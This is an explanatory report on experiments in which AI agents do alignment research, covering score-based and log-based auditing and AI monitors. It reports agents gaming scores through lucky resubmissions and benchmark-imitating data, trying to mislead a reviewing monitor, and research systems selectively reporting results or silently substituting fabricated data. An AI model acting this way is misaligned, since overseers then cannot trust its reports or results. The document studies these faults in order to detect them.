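For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents could read each other's results, and together they tried roughly 150 methods for a typical failure.

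Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training closed. If the original model answers honestly 40% of the time and the trained model 85%, training has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the scores. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well overall by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

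| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Target model | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows is false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
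| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
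| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each figure is the best of many noisy scores, so it is probably somewhat too high. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. For each failure, they then chose the leading method with the best hidden score for two further tests. The first was Petri, an automated audit in which an AI tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversations of one, three or five turns. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The second test applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large,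 and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted. When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the results did not generalise.

These scores are output assurance because each comes from testing a particular trained model. Together they also give some evidence of how reliably the agents produce repairs. But with 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and only for problems similar to these ten.

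### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs about 150 times. The scoring increased the agents' advantage, because a human idea that improved three benchmarks but slightly worsened a fourth scored zero and couldn't be revised. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods in quantities people can't match, at about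 $4 an hour in model costs compared with the $150 they paid the human researchers.

Their other comparison is fairer to the humans. They gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that on problems like these, the agents already know enough of the literature to start without help.

### How the agents cheated

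An AI monitor also read the record of how the agents had developed each method, including their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases involved more than one of these.

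Only one of the 39 cheating attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method. The resubmission was identifiable from the records but would not have been from the scores alone, because a lucky score looks the same as an earned one. By using the records, the study assessed the generator as well as its artifacts.

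The true number of cases depends on how many the monitor missed. If it caught half, there were about 78. The agents and the final reviewer were the same model, so the reviewer could share the agents' view of what counts as acceptable. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection. The evidence would also be weaker if developers trained agents to produce records that look honest, since Google's accidental penalty made a model hide more of its shortcuts.

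### From small models to a production model

In an early test of a more realistic case, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the agent had been optimising its score on that audit, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

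Chen and colleagues list several other limits. They didn't test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods harm abilities outside the three they measured. Some failures may have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. Others may appear only when a model works for days, which would make it impractical to try 150 methods. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the evidence better.

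An earlier Anthropic study shows how a result can fail to carry over. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. For example, if the teacher scores 60% on a test and the strong model could reach 80% with correct supervision, a method that gets the strong model to 64.6% recovers 0.23 of the gap, and one that gets it to 79.4% recovers 0.97.

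The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked with a shared forum and a server that scored their methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

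The strong model in this experiment had only about 4 billion parameters, and the weak one about half a billion. The Decoder's headline says the gains vanished in production. An online summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, reports a statistically insignificant improvement of 0.5 points on a production version of Claude Sonnet.

The score of 0.97 was an accurate measure of the artifact, but only for the models and data that produced it. The agents may have found a method that depends on quirks of those models. The failure of single-benchmark optimisation in the later study is consistent with this, though a production model also differs from a small one in many other ways. Because all nine agents worked on the same problem, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such agents find methods that carry over. To estimate that rate, researchers would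 have to repeat the experiment on many problems and test each winning method in production.

### Judging research from the paper or from the records

The most direct comparison of output and process evidence comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. They looked for four faults:

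- choosing easy benchmarks to make a method look good
- data leakage, in which a model learns from the data that will be used to test it
- reporting whichever measure of success looks best
- running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result

The task was invented so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether it was accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth position.

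The systems made some of these mistakes without prompting. Asked to choose four of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory picked the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18.0% of the time when the list included no earlier results. This rose to 47.1% when the list included the best previous score for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

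To detect data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. Without leakage, a method should then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or data it made up, and it didn't always report this in its papers.

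Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting by giving each system five versions of a project and asking which was best. Each version had results on training data, on validation data (which researchers use to choose between methods) and on test data, which should play no part in the choice. They then reversed the test results, so that the worst version on the other data had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the change but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

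Suppose a system tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking successful. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. A paper that describes only that method can be accurate in every sentence, but without the record of the other 19, a reader can easily miss that the result is probably luck.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so a guess would be right half the time. When a fault, such as data leakage, was rare or absent in the systems' own work, they planted it by editing the code and the logs. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for the fault using either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. In both cases it also had a description of the task and rules for detecting the fault.

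| Fault | Paper alone: accuracy | Faults caught | False alarms | With logs and code: accuracy | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

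The auditor did little better than guessing when it saw only the paper. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference have one of these faults. At the overall rates in the table, an auditor that saw only the papers would accept 53 of the faulty ones and about 501 sound ones, so 9.6% of accepted papers would be faulty, compared with 10% of submissions. With the logs and code as well, it would accept about 22 faulty papers and 630 sound ones, which would lower the faulty share to 3.3%. It would still reject 270 sound papers, so a conference could use it to decide which papers need a closer look but not to make the final decision.

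The paper reports p-values below one in 10 million for all four faults. The accuracies don't seem to support a value that low for the smallest difference, on easy benchmarks. A simple test that treats the 200 projects in each condition as independent gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still good evidence that the extra material helped.

How far the result applies elsewhere is less clear. The auditor was an AI model from 2025, and a human expert or a newer model might find more from the paper alone. Unlike real reviewers, the auditor also knew which fault to look for. Editing a log to plant a fault may leave inconsistencies that make the fault easier to find.

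The experiment also combined two kinds of evidence, logs and code. Logs show how the system worked, but a conference could treat the code as part of the finished product, in which case reading it is output assurance. Data leakage, where the gain was largest, is often visible in the code. To detect selective reporting, the auditor needs a record of the process that includes the discarded runs. A version of the experiment with four groups (paper only, paper and code, paper and logs, and everything) would separate the effects of code and logs, and could also include human reviewers.

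Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers. That seems reasonable because the systems produce these records anyway, even if human reviewers would gain less from them than this auditor did. They add that their methods may not detect misconduct that never appears in the logs.

### Success on everyday research tasks

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving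 monitoring training runs and 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve models.

These figures describe the agents overall, so a researcher still has to check each piece of work. If 54% of the agents' work is faulty and a reviewer catches 90% of the faults, about 10.5% of the work that passes review will be faulty. If the reviewer catches 99%, the share falls to about 1.2%.

The estimate also depends on who or what judged success. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it had used an AI agent to classify each outcome and had left out uncertain cases. It updated its method for the November comparison. If, for example, 30% of tasks are left out as uncertain and agents succeed on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain cases probably include much of the open-ended research that is hardest to judge, so a success rate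 that excludes them is least informative about such research.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose agents always succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers raise the share of easy tasks from 22% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. The actual agents surely did improve, since OpenAI released better models over this period, but the figure combines both effects.

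*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". It also reports that the day after OpenAI released its collection of mathematics papers in October, the company withdrew three of them because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave could affect as many papers and be much harder to find than a sign error in mathematics, which can be traced through later results.

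### Testing work that nobody can score

The results on the hidden benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study are good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass the visible ones. But people could also score every hidden test, in which the agents moved from one measure of deception to another or from a small model to a larger one. The study did not test the agents on questions that no benchmark could score, such as whether a collection of studies shows that a new kind of AI system is safe.

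Researchers could test this gap with questions that people couldn't settle at first but can now. For example, Wen and colleagues' winning method recovered 97% of the performance gap in a small model. Before anyone tried it in production, an agent could have assessed in writing whether it would also help a production model. Reviewers would have had to judge the agent's argument without knowing the answer, which the production test later provided.

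An experiment could train agents only on tasks that people can score, then give them many research questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. Each agent would see only the evidence available before the answer was known. Reviewers who also didn't know the answer would accept or reject the agent's conclusions, some after reading only its paper and others after reading its logs as well. The experiment would measure how often reviewers accepted wrong conclusions, and whether agents that did well on the scored tasks also did well on the research questions. Bowkis and colleagues propose several similar experiments, including one that compares training signals by how well the resulting agents solve research problems that were completed after the agents were trained.

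The main difficulty is finding enough questions. The experiment would need about 200 wrong conclusions in each group to distinguish reviewers who accept 20% of them from reviewers who accept 10%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, because more research has been completed since that cutoff. The results would have to carry over to stronger models, which may write more persuasive arguments for wrong conclusions.

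Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing agents' predictions on sets of related events. This would show whether agents become overconfident when several studies share an assumption, as they might in an overall safety assessment.

Even a large experiment of this kind would use only questions that someone eventually answered. Questions that remain open may be harder in ways that make agents and reviewers more likely to go wrong. Poor results on the answered questions would be a strong reason not to rely on agents for the open ones. Good results would be weaker evidence for relying on them, because researchers would still have to argue that the open questions are similar enough to the answered ones.
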